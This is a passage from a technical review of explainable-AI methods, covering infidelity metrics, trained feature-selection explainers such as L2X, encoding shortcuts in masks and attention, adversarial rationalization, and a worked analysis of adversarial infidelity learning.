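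Iselborn and colleagues write that the Directed Prediction Change measures the same property as infidelity does with small perturbations, but the two tests agree only partly. Since low infidelity is good and a high Directed Prediction Change is good, matching rankings should give a correlation of −1. Leaving LIME aside, the rank correlations for the four models were between −0.42 and −0.71. For LIME alone they were −0.83 and −0.64 on two models, −0.07 on the third, and +0.70 on the neural network for credit records, where the two tests ranked the settings in largely opposite orders. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the last result to infidelity, whose values for those settings were almost identical apart from a few outliers. That may be so, but the tests also use different information. The Directed Prediction Change adds signs to the deletion test but, like that test, ignores the sizes of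 the scores, which infidelity's squared error takes into account. The Directed Prediction Change is also less accurate on pictures, where each step replaces many pixels at once and has to combine their signs.

### How researchers use infidelity now

Sarpong and Commey treat infidelity and max-sensitivity as standard measures in their 2026 survey, but researchers use the same name for rather different tests, depending on how they perturb the input and what they do to the scores first.

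Many researchers now perturb features with small random noise instead of removing them. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, compared explanations of models fitted to a hundred physics equations. They classed infidelity as a measure of robustness and computed it with perturbations drawn from a distribution with the same correlations as the training data but a thousandth of the variance. Because these perturbations are small and centred on zero, the explanation that minimises infidelity is close to the gradient. One of the methods they compared returns the gradient, so it has an advantage on this measure.

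Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, also used small noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and 50 draws per image. They introduce a variant of Integrated Gradients that replaces the baseline image with a state of maximum uncertainty in the model's prediction. On six ImageNet networks, the method improved most clearly on a different score, and they describe its infidelity only as competitive. Small differences in infidelity at this sample size deserve little weight, because Iselborn and colleagues found very noisy infidelity estimates even with far more draws.

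Rescaling can do more damage than noise. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* covers eleven methods on ImageNet and ten medical image datasets. The researchers rescaled every heat-map to run from 0 to 1 before computing any score, which erases the signs and sizes that infidelity depends on. In the worked example, this turns the Shapley values (2.5, 0.5, 0) into (1, 0.2, 0) and raises their infidelity from 0.125 to 1.97. For one standard ImageNet network, the eleven methods' average infidelities ranged only from 0.075 to 0.090, with standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.19. Over 5,000 images, a gap of 0.015 between two averages is probably not chance, but it is much smaller than the variation between images.

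The same benchmark shows how including max-sensitivity in a ranking can mislead. Occlusion had the worst infidelity of the eleven methods on that network, but its max-sensitivity was exactly zero. That put it first on stability and helped raise its average rank to the middle of the table. A zero on real photographs more likely means that the small perturbations left the coarse map unchanged than that the explanation is unusually trustworthy.

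Some researchers have kept the stability measure, sensitivity, and dropped infidelity. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used average and maximum sensitivity on 32 tabular datasets but measured faithfulness by other means. LIME was generally the most stable of their three methods and also the least faithful. Among models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 90 to 95 per cent, on cases that every model classified correctly, LIME's average sensitivity was 0.18, against 1.36 for KernelSHAP and 0.64 for removing one feature at a time. Average faithfulness was 0.13 for LIME, 0.28 for KernelSHAP and 0.82 for single-feature removal. The 0.82 overstates how faithful single-feature removal is because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, that method and the faithfulness test work in much the same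 way. Single-feature removal also produced the largest maximum sensitivity in the study, 72.6, in a group where its average sensitivity never exceeded 0.9.

Infidelity scores are easier to interpret when compared with those of explanations that contain no information about the model. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated product photographs and tested whether heat-maps could serve as evidence for its classifications. As controls, they included constant maps made without using the detector. On 184 images, the controls had infidelities of about 1.1 to 1.2, while three gradient-based methods scored between 1.22 and 3.31, so all three were worse by this measure than a map that does not depend on the model. The controls also had a max-sensitivity of zero, as all constant explanations do.

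## Explainers trained to select features, and their shortcuts, 2018 to 2019

LIME and KernelSHAP start from scratch on every input and query the given model thousands of times before returning any scores. This is tolerable when explaining one refused loan, but explaining a million takes a great deal of computation. An alternative is to train a second network, the explainer, which takes an input and outputs a score for each feature in a single pass. Training the explainer also takes considerable computation, but it only has to be done once.

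*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which several later methods build on. L2X took less time than LIME or KernelSHAP to explain 10,000 inputs from small synthetic datasets, even counting its training time.

### What L2X optimises

Nobody has a stock of correct explanations for an explainer to copy, so it needs some other target. L2X uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The user chooses k, the number of features to select, and the explainer looks for the selection S that has the highest mutual information with the given model's output Y:

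I(X_S; Y) = E[log P(Y | X_S)] + H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before any feature is known. It does not depend on which features are selected, so the explainer only has to find the features that leave the least uncertainty about the output.

In the worked example, suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others, and treat the three possible outputs (0, 2 and 3) as classes. The output then has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Knowing x1 removes 1 bit, knowing x2 removes half a bit, and knowing x3 removes nothing. Knowing both x1 and x2 removes all 1.5 bits. Mutual information ranks the features in the same order as the occlusion scores, but it ignores the size of the outputs, so none of these numbers would change if the model returned 300 instead of 3.

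For a real model, P(Y | X_S) is out of reach. The given model accepts only complete inputs, and the probability of an output given ten words is an average over all the ways of filling in the rest of the text. Chen and colleagues therefore train an approximator, a network that receives the input with the unselected features set to zero and predicts the given model's output. If Q is the approximator's prediction, then

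E[log P(Y | X_S)] ≥ E[log Q(Y | X_S)],

with equality only when Q matches P. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. Training the approximator brings the bound closer to the true value, and training the explainer searches for selections that raise it.

### Choosing k features with the Gumbel-softmax trick

L2X cannot try every way to choose ten words from a 400-word review, because there are more than 10^19. It also cannot learn by gradients from a hard choice, where each feature is either in or out, because a small change to the explainer usually leaves the selection the same. L2X therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax trick to replace the hard choice with a soft one, which gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1.

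1. The explainer gives each feature a probability, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).
2. L2X adds a random number to the logarithm of each probability. The number is −log(−log u), with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Picking the feature with the highest total would now be a random draw with exactly the explainer's probabilities.
3. Instead of picking the highest total, L2X divides the totals by a temperature and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. Totals of 1, 0.5 and −1 become weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the temperature that Chen and colleagues use, they become 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00.
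4. L2X repeats the draw k times with new random numbers, keeps each feature's largest weight, and multiplies the features by these weights.

Two draws can give the same feature, so the soft mask sometimes covers fewer than k features. With the probabilities above and k = 2, this happens 46 per cent of the time. The explainer samples randomly only during training. Afterwards, it scores the features once and selects the k highest.

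Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They used L2X to select ten words per review, blanked the others, and ran the network again. It gave the same answer as before for about 90 per cent of reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4 per cent of 500 reviews. On pictures of the digits 3 and 8, keeping only four of 49 patches preserved the model's answer 95.8 per cent of the time. These are sufficiency tests, so they don't show whether the unselected features also mattered.

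*Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes VIBI as keeping the design of L2X but also pulling the feature scores towards a prior shared by all inputs, to make explanations briefer. INVASE, from 2019, drops L2X's fixed number of selected features, k. It decides on each feature separately and penalizes every feature it selects, so a simple input can get a shorter explanation than a complicated one.

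### How a selection can carry the answer

L2X trains the explainer and the approximator together to make the approximator predict well. The explainer can therefore learn to signal the class through its choice of which features to mask. This problem is known as encoding, and Liang and colleagues call it a combinatorial shortcut. In their hypothetical example, an explainer masks the first half of every positive input and the second half of every negative one. The approximator can then predict the class from which half is masked, regardless of what the visible half contains.

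In the worked example, the explainer can use a code that selects only one feature. If it always selected the same feature, it could convey at most 1 bit, but the following rule conveys all 1.5 bits.

| Values of x1 and x2 | Feature selected | What the approximator receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 either | x1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | x1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | x2 | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |

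The value x2 = 1 alone is compatible with an output of 0 or 3. It identifies the output here only because the explainer never selects x2 in any other case. So at the input (1, 1, 1) the explanation is x2, although removing x1 lowers the output three times as much as removing x2 does. Selecting x3 at that input would identify the output just as well, but would credit it to a feature that the model never uses.

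The approximator is perfectly accurate under this rule, so its accuracy does not reveal the shortcut. The given model was not trained with the explainer and does not decode the selection, so f(0, 1, 0) is 0, not 3. This is a good reason to test selections on the given model, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Shortcuts in attention, and two remedies

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, showed such a code forming in attention, where the weights act as a soft mask. They trained sentiment classifiers on IMDB reviews and added the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The networks computed attention from the whole review but could place it only on its first five words and the four added tokens. Because the added tokens were the same in every review, they carried no information, and a network that attended to informative words would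 give them little weight.

The networks attended to these tokens. In a network that simply summed the weighted words, "A" received 68.0 per cent of the attention in positive reviews, while "B", "C" and "D" together received 93.4 per cent in negative reviews. The rest of the network could predict the sentiment from which token received the attention. The design encouraged such a shortcut, since the first five words of a review seldom contain its verdict. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such codes can form than of how often they do.

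Bai and colleagues trace the problem to how the data arise. A network can learn what a set of visible features implies only if the masks are unrelated to the answer, much as a clinical trial needs treatments that are unrelated to the patients' health. A trained explainer chooses each mask after reading the whole input, so the masks are far from random. Bai and colleagues propose two remedies.

*Random attention pretraining* trains the later part of the network with random masks, freezes it, and then trains the attention. In the worked example, an approximator trained this way would learn that x2 = 1 leaves outputs of 0 and 3 equally likely, so the code in the table would stop working.

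*Instance weighting* multiplies the loss on each training example by P(y) / P(y | m), where y is the answer and m is the mask. Examples whose masks reveal the answer therefore count for less. In the table's code, an output of 3 has a probability of 1/4 overall but is certain when the mask shows x2, so those examples get a weight of 1/4. The method assumes that every answer sometimes occurs with every mask. The finished code breaks this assumption because x2 is visible only when the output is 3, and weighting cannot add the missing examples.

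The next table gives the share of attention on the four meaningless tokens in the training data.

| Network after the attention | Reviews | No remedy | Random pretraining | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Simple sum | negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| Recurrent convolutional | positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| Recurrent convolutional | negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

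Weighting slightly raised one of the four shares, from 17.0 to 20.5 per cent, but it nearly removed the difference between the classes in both networks, and a code depends on that difference. Random pretraining cut all four shares but left a difference between the classes, mostly because the simple network still put 20.2 per cent of its attention on "C" in negative reviews. The frozen network may have treated "C" as a faintly negative word. Bai and colleagues note that in the word vectors they used, "A" lies slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three tokens lie closer to "bad".

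They then gave L2X's explainer the output of the model being explained as an extra input. The scores below are the percentages of cases in which that model repeated its original answer when run on the selected features alone.

| Explainer | IMDB | Yelp reviews | Digits 3 and 8 | Pullovers and shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 89.2 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 77.3 |
| L2X given the output | 48.8 | 77.8 | 94.9 | 85.3 |
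| The same, with random pretraining | 97.1 | 99.0 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| The same, with weighting | 94.3 | 87.7 | 99.8 | 95.4 |

On IMDB, giving the explainer the answer as an extra input lowered the score to chance, although it helped on the pictures. The IMDB explainer tended to select words such as "and", along with rare words that the model's vocabulary groups together. This is as would be expected if the selection were a code, since an explainer that already has the answer can use its whole selection to pass it on.

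Neither remedy works reliably. Random pretraining did best on text but badly on digits, and weighting scored slightly below plain L2X on Yelp. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network learns little about images from random masks because a few random pixels seldom reveal a digit, whereas a few random words often reveal the sentiment of a review.

### When different selections score equally well

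An explainer can also pick the wrong features without any code. Liang and colleagues point out that different groups of features can lead to similar predictions, leaving no basis for choosing between them. In the earlier two-thermometer example, both readings have the same mutual information with the output, so L2X's objective does not favor the one the model uses. Once L2X has selected either reading, adding the other does not increase the mutual information.

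In the worked example, x1 and x2 tie at the input (1, 1, 1) even though the features are independent. Knowing x1 leaves outputs of 2 and 3 equally likely, and knowing x2 leaves 0 and 3 equally likely. The actual output, 3, has probability one half in both cases, so mutual information gives no reason to choose x1 over x2.

Text is highly redundant. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that contains "The food is very delicious" and "and I like it very much". Either phrase is enough to predict a positive label. Once an explainer has found one, adding the other barely improves the prediction, so training does little to make the explainer find it. Redundancy can also mislead. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) notes that several correlated parts of a text can all predict the label well when only one of them would be a plausible explanation.

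### An adversary on the words left out

Encoding and redundancy both leave useful evidence among the unselected features. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues use this leftover evidence as a training signal for selective rationalization, in which a selector picks words from a text (the rationale) and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. They add an adversary, the complement predictor, which tries to classify the text from the words left out.

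The predictor and the adversary each minimise their own cross-entropy, the average surprise at the correct label. Call these losses L_p for the predictor and L_u for the adversary. The selector minimises

L_p + λ_g · max(L_p − L_u + h, 0) + λ_s · (length penalty) + λ_c · (fragmentation penalty).

The first term rewards selections that predict the label. The second penalises the selector unless the adversary's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least the margin h. The last two limit the number of selected words and of separate pieces. The λs set the weight of each term. Since a hard selection of words has no gradient, Yu and colleagues train the selector by reinforcement learning, with the predictors' accuracies in place of their losses.

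The adversary also discourages codes. If a selector signals the label by keeping only the first or the last word, the adversary receives nearly all the evidence, and the position of the gap also reveals the label. Yu and colleagues prove that any selection meeting their three conditions (sufficiency, the margin, and compactness) minimises the objective if the two predictors are powerful enough. The theorem does not guarantee that such a selection exists, since a text may contain more evidence than fits in the permitted rationale.

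Their other proposal is an introspective selector, which first classifies the full text and then picks words using the predicted label. This improves accuracy but makes it easier to encode the label in the choice of words, for the same reason L2X did badly on IMDB when given the output.

The main experiment used beer reviews in which people had marked the words about appearance. Precision is the percentage of selected words that people had marked, and recall is the percentage of marked words that the selector chose. A classifier given the full reviews was right 87.59 per cent of the time.

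| Selector | Accuracy, 10% of words | Precision, 10% of words | Recall, 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.05 | 86.14 | 79.98 |
| Ordinary, with adversary | 83.45 | 86.54 | 85.16 |
| Introspective | 87.10 | 68.37 | 59.63 |
| Introspective, with adversary | 86.16 | 85.67 | 79.40 |

The introspective selector without an adversary nearly matched the full-text classifier but chose much worse words. Adding the adversary recovered most of the lost word quality and lowered accuracy by about one point. For the ordinary selector, the adversary mainly improved recall, which is consistent with its penalty on leaving evidence out.

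Precision and recall compare the selection with human opinion, so they measure plausibility. A more direct test measures how well a predictor does on the words left out of the selection. Yu and colleagues ran this test on shorter reviews that covered only appearance, and on sentences where the task was to name the relation between two marked words.

| Selector | Left-out accuracy, beer | Left-out accuracy, relations |
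|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary, with adversary | 73.2 | 30.9 |
| Introspective | 85.8 | 56.6 |
| Introspective, with adversary | 73.6 | 29.1 |
| Everything selected, nothing left out | 51.3 | 4.9 |

The adversary made a large difference to the introspective selector but almost none to the ordinary selector on beer reviews, where it could still predict the label from the left-out words far more often than chance. The true accuracies for the adversarial versions may be somewhat higher, because Yu and colleagues reported the accuracy of the adversary itself, which had to learn while the selector kept changing. For the other selectors, they trained a separate predictor on the left-out words.

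The method did less well in a further test, which involved matching related questions from a technical help forum. Yu and colleagues scored retrieval by mean average precision, where higher is better. With the adversary, the introspective selector scored 48.55 from the selected words and 48.37 from the words left out. They attribute the small gap partly to questions that contain many informative words and partly to training that may have stopped too early.

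Two people also tried to guess the sentiment of beer reviews with the rationale blanked out. With the ordinary selector's rationales removed, they were right 63.5 per cent of the time and said they had too little to go on in 43.5 per cent of cases. With the introspective adversarial selector's rationales removed, these figures were 58.0 and 54.0 per cent. The second selector adds both introspection and an adversary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversary.

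When Yu and colleagues demanded very short rationales for beer reviews, the ordinary selector often picked colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these reviews open with the beer's colour, and the selector could use colours as a code, assigning some to positive reviews and others to negative ones. Its accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the full text. The adversarial version reached 80.4 per cent and picked phrases such as "thick lacing" and "pretty gross".

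In these systems, the predictor is the classifier. It learns from the true labels, and its behaviour changes along with the selector's, so there is no fixed model to explain. An adversary can also be trained against a given model's outputs, as Liang and colleagues did in 2020, but Yu and colleagues were building a classifier that explains itself. Giving the predictor only the rationale doesn't guarantee that the rationale contains the reasons for the decision, though people often call such classifiers faithful by design on that basis. The selector has read the whole text and can use a code to pass its own decision to the predictor.

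### Rationalization since 2024

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, keep the test on the left-out words but use one network for all three roles. The network outputs a soft mask for each class and learns these masks from its own classifications of the selected and left-out words. It learns to classify only from complete texts, so it has no opportunity to learn a code from the masked ones.

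They also compared the older designs on film reviews and on abstracts about invasive species. Adding an adversary to the ordinary pair of networks raised comprehensiveness from 0.210 to 0.354 on the reviews and from 0.367 to 0.472 on the abstracts, but agreement with human markings on the reviews fell from 0.516 to 0.458. Their own network had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets, at 0.851 and 0.697. A high score was to be expected, because its training penalises confident predictions from the left-out words, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. Its sufficiency on the abstracts was worse than either older design's.

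Rationales that meet all three of Yu and colleagues' conditions may still fail to convince people. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) examines judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and one of its two methods imposes those conditions on a mask optimised separately for each text. The disagreement stated in the title counts against the plausibility of the rationales but does not settle whether they are faithful.

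Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, instead train an attacker against the predictor. The attacker selects words from a text that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can find full stops in negative reviews. The predictor then has to learn to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, giving each class the same probability. On beer reviews, this method's selections overlapped more with human markings than those of the ordinary pair of networks in all nine comparisons, by up to 9.0 points of F1, which combines precision and recall. Each text result comes from a single training run.

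To motivate their method, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random 10 per cent of each review, and it reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little sentiment. They conclude that the first predictor had learned from meaningless patterns. But it did poorly on new reviews, so memorisation could account for much of the 95 per cent.

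An earlier paper from the same research group, *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), dropped the reward for selecting words that predict the label. It trains the selector only to find words whose removal changes the prediction as much as possible. Suppose that good-looking beers also tend to taste good. Comments on taste then help to predict the rating for appearance, but removing them changes the prediction little as long as the comments on appearance remain. The method improved F1 over the best competing method by up to 10.4 points, from 53.1 to 63.5. It should have more trouble when either of two phrases is enough to predict the label, because removing only one also changes the prediction little, so the selector gets little reward until it removes both.

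Other recent methods use no adversary. *Breaking Free from MMI* selects the words that produce the largest internal representation in the network, on the grounds that a network responds weakly to input it has not learned to use. Liu and colleagues report that these selections agree better with human markings than those of methods based on mutual information. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, return to a selector and a predictor with a target length, and train small networks to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger one. This made the small networks more accurate. But a code also preserves accuracy, and if the larger network had learned one, the small networks would learn it too.

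## Adversarial infidelity learning: training against the unselected features, 2020

In 2020, Liang and colleagues used an adversary much like Yu and colleagues' to explain a given model. They trained an explainer to select features so that one network could predict the model's output from the selected features, but a second network could not predict it from the unselected ones. They called the training against the second network adversarial infidelity learning (AIL).

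The "infidelity" in the name refers to the second network's failure to predict the output, not to INFD. More of this infidelity is better, because unimportant features should be poor predictors of the output.

### Three networks around a fixed model

The explainer takes the input x and the given model's output y, and returns a score for each feature. The k features with the highest scores, where the user chooses k, form the selected set S, and the rest form the unselected set U. The approximator predicts y from the input with the features in U set to zero, and the adversary predicts y from the input with the features in S set to zero. Training needs the given model's outputs but no true labels.

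Ideally, the explainer would take the whole model as an input, since an explanation should depend on the model. Feeding an arbitrary model into a network is hard, so Liang and colleagues compromise by giving the explainer the model's output. They worry that a mask computed from the input alone might be unrelated to the model, and that the explainer needs more information to learn from because it has no correct masks to copy. The output helps more with the second problem than the first, because it contains the model's answer but not how the model computed it. It also lets the explainer encode that answer in the mask, which seems to be what went wrong when L2X received the output on IMDB.

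Liang and colleagues train an approximator on the selected features rather than run the given model on them. The given model never learned to handle blanked inputs, so its output on a blanked input may differ from the best prediction that the visible features allow. But an approximator, unlike the given model, can learn to decode the mask.

### The objective and Theorem 1

L2X maximises the mutual information between the selected features and the output. Liang and colleagues subtract the mutual information between the unselected features and the output:

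maximise I(x_S; y) − I(x_U; y).

Both terms contain H(y), the uncertainty about the output before any feature is known, so it cancels, leaving the average of log p(y | x_S) − log p(y | x_U). Theorem 1 in the 2020 paper states that choosing the S that maximises this difference separately for each input solves the whole problem, and that every solution agrees with this rule almost everywhere.

In the worked example, f(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x2, each feature is again 0 or 1 with equal chance, and k is 2. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 3. Selecting x1 and x2 makes this output certain, while x3 alone leaves it at its overall probability of 1/4, so the difference is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. For each of the other two pairs, the output has a probability of 1/2 given the selected pair and 1/2 given the feature left out, so the difference is 0. The three pairs' average scores over all inputs are as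 follows.

| Selected | I(x_S; y) | I(x_U; y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

L2X would pick the same pair, since the first column already has a clear winner. The adversary only widens the lead.

Theorem 1 justifies the objective for the probabilities above, which are for a set S fixed in advance, but the networks don't necessarily learn those. A network trained on the explainer's own selections learns probabilities that also depend on which features the explainer chose to show, so it can read a code carried by that choice.

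### The training procedure

The method replaces the two information terms with the networks' prediction errors. L_s is the approximator's average loss and L_u is the adversary's. Both use cross-entropy when the output is a class and squared error when it is a quantity. Training proceeds in these steps.

1. Run the given model on every training input and store the outputs.
2. Take a batch of inputs and outputs. The explainer scores the features, and Gumbel-softmax draws, as in L2X, turn the scores into a soft mask covering roughly k features.
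3. Multiply the inputs by the mask for the approximator, and by the reversed mask for the adversary.
4. Hold the explainer fixed. Update the approximator to lower L_s and the adversary to lower L_u.
5. Hold both predictors fixed. Update the explainer to lower L_s − w·L_u, where w is the weight of the adversary.
6. Return to step 2 with a new batch.

After training, both predictors can be discarded, and each explanation takes one run of the given model and one of the explainer. In step 5, raising the adversary's loss always improves the explainer's objective, whereas in Yu and colleagues' method the penalty disappears once the adversary's loss exceeds the predictor's by a set margin.

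Liang and colleagues extend the method with a warm start. Early in training, the approximator predicts badly, so its errors are a poor guide to which features the explainer should select. The researchers therefore pull the explainer's scores towards those of gradient × input, and weaken this pull as training goes on. Gradient × input is a fast existing method that multiplies the slope of the output with respect to each feature by the feature's value.

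In the worked example, gradient × input gives the same scores as occlusion, so it also scores x1 as zero at the input (0, 1, 1). It is therefore a rough guide, which is a good reason to let its influence fade. It also requires access to the model's gradients, whereas the method without the warm start works on any model that returns outputs.

### Two copies of one feature

The adversary matters when fidelity alone leaves a tie. Suppose y is a fair coin toss, x1 and x2 both equal y, x3 is noise, and k is 2.

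| Selected | Left out | I(x_S; y) | I(x_U; y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 and x3 | x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three selections predict the output perfectly, so L2X's objective does not favor x2 over noise once x1 is selected. With the adversary, only the first row gets the full bit. This is what Liang and colleagues mean by saying that the unselected features supply extra supervision, and their argument holds in this example.

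The adversary also helps when two features matter only together. Let y be 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and let k be 1. No single feature carries any information about y, so x1, x2 and the noise feature x3 tie at 0 bits on fidelity alone. Selecting x3 leaves the adversary with both x1 and x2 and scores −1, while selecting x1 or x2 leaves it with only one of them and scores 0.

If the given model in the example of the two copies reads only x1, then x2 is an unused feature. The table stays the same, because the training data consist of inputs and outputs, and x2 still equals the output in every example. AIL therefore still selects x2, and it would select the same pair for a model that reads only x2 or one that multiplies the two. The objective measures where the information is in the data, so it can't distinguish between models that give the same outputs on the same data. The warm start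 does distinguish between them, because the gradient for an unused feature is zero, but the warm start's influence fades.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the same split in Shapley values, which require an output for inputs with some features missing. One method averages over the missing features' likely values given the known ones, which keeps the correlations in the data. The other varies the missing features independently of the known ones, which breaks the correlations. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. They then included body mass index, which the model did not use, in the explanation. Body mass index received credit when the correlations were kept, and the other features received relatively less, but it received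 none when the correlations were broken.

They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one test, they explained a model that predicts loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's top-ranked features, up to ten, with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations, since changing a feature the model doesn't use has no effect. In another test, they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and checked which explanations of a fitted model recovered those genes. The version that keeps correlations found more of them, because the fitted model used some genes but not others that carried similar information.

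By this division, AIL is true to the data. That suits a biologist looking for candidate genes, but not the question Liang and colleagues set themselves, which is what features the given model primarily uses to generate its output. A refused borrower who was told about x2 could change it and still be refused. In this example, the error is easy to detect by changing x2 alone and running the given model again, but AIL never runs the model on a changed input.

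### Theorem 2 and what the mask reveals

Liang and colleagues also designed AIL to stop the explainer from encoding the output in its choice of features. They state in Theorem 2 that AIL encourages the mask to be independent of the output. Their proof assumes that minimising the mutual information between the unselected features and the output makes the two independent. The conclusion then follows because the blanks in the adversary's input show which features are missing, so if this input carries no information about the output, neither does the mask.

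But minimising a quantity does not always bring it to zero. The following derivation, which is not in the 2020 paper, shows what the objective rewards when it doesn't. Let m be the mask, and suppose that both predictors can tell which features are blanked. The approximator then receives m and x_S, and the adversary receives m and x_U. The chain rule for mutual information splits what each of them learns into a part from the mask and a part from the values:

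I(m, x_S; y) = I(m; y) + I(x_S; y | m)

I(m, x_U; y) = I(m; y) + I(x_U; y | m).

The explainer's objective is the first line minus w times the second, which equals

(1 − w)·I(m; y) + I(x_S; y | m) − w·I(x_U; y | m).

When w = 1, the information carried by the mask itself drops out of the objective, so a code is neither directly rewarded nor directly penalised. This improves on L2X, which rewards a code in full, but "encouraged" is too strong a word for the effect on independence. When w is below 1, a share of 1 − w of the reward remains. Liang and colleagues set w to 1 on every dataset except MNIST, where they used 0.001, which left 99.9 per cent of the direct reward for encoding in place.

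The code from the worked example selects x2 when the output is 3 and x1 otherwise. This gives the approximator all 1.5 bits of information, but it also gives the adversary 1 bit. The next table compares this code with two fixed selections.

| Selection | No adversary | w = 0.001 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, always x1 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| k = 1, the code | 1.5 | 1.499 | 0.5 |
| k = 2, always x1 and x2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

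With k = 1 and no adversary, the code scores higher than the honest selection. Its lead is almost as large at w = 0.001, and the two tie at w = 1. At w = 2, the honest selection would score 0 bits and the code −0.5. A weight above 1 would therefore have the effect Theorem 2 describes, but it would also prioritize keeping information out of U over predicting the output from S.

With k = 2, the theorem's assumption can hold. The objective is at most H(y), here 1.5 bits, and reaches this maximum only if the approximator gets all the information about the output and the adversary gets none, even from the mask. An optimal selection must therefore have a mask that is independent of the output. This is true for any positive weight, but at a weight of 0.001, a code that gives both predictors all the information falls short of the maximum by only a thousandth of H(y), a difference that training could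 easily miss.

A mask completely independent of the answer is not always desirable. When x1 is 0, the worked example returns 0 whatever x2 is, so a good explanation might show only x1 there, and both x1 and x2 elsewhere. The number of features shown would then reveal whether the output is 0, even without a code. In their paper on attention, Bai and colleagues, who include Liang, ask for masks unrelated to the answer only while the later part of the network is learning, and note that the ideal explanation may still be related to the answer. They describe the 2020 method as encouraging a gap between how well the selected and unselected features predict, and instead propose random pretraining and weighting against shortcuts. That suggests they did not consider the shortcut problem solved.

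### Flipped labels and weak adversaries

In the implementation, Liang and colleagues depart from step 5 by lowering the adversary's loss on the flipped output, 1 − y, instead of raising its loss on the true output, y. They cite *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) for this technique, which comes from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another tries to distinguish them from real data.

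Flipping the labels gives the explainer a stronger gradient when it most needs to improve. Suppose there are two classes and the adversary gives the correct one a probability q. The explainer learns through the gradient of its loss with respect to the adversary's raw score, before that score becomes a probability. This gradient has size 1 − q if the explainer is trained to raise the adversary's loss, and size q if it is trained with flipped labels. When the adversary predicts well, with q = 0.99, the sizes are 0.01 and 0.99, so flipping makes the gradient 99 times as large. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced such networks, recommends a similar change because it gives stronger gradients early in training. Flipping also keeps the explainer's adversarial loss from falling below zero. Without it, the explainer could lower its loss without limit by making the adversary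 extremely wrong on a few inputs. Yu and colleagues had avoided this in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* by using accuracies, which are bounded.

The price is that the explainer no longer optimises the stated objective. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that, after flipping, the two networks no longer play a zero-sum game, and a single value function cannot describe it. For AIL with two classes, the damage to the theory is limited. If the adversary's probabilities are correct and it gives the first class a probability p, the flipped loss averages

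−p·log(1 − p) − (1 − p)·log p.

This is a convex function of p, so its average is lowest when the unselected features give the adversary no information beyond the overall frequency of each class. The ideal for U is the same as before.

Flipping the labels does change the trade-off against fidelity. With flipped labels, the explainer's loss is about 6.6 bits when the adversary gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, compared with 1 bit when the adversary guesses. With the original loss, the difference is just under 1 bit. Flipping therefore penalizes leftover information, including any code in the mask, more heavily than the cancellation at w = 1 implies. On MNIST, with a weight of 0.001, the extra penalty is still less than a hundredth of a bit. Flipping is also awkward for outputs that are themselves probabilities. An output of 0.5 flips to 0.5, so the loss on that input rewards the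 explainer for helping the adversary.

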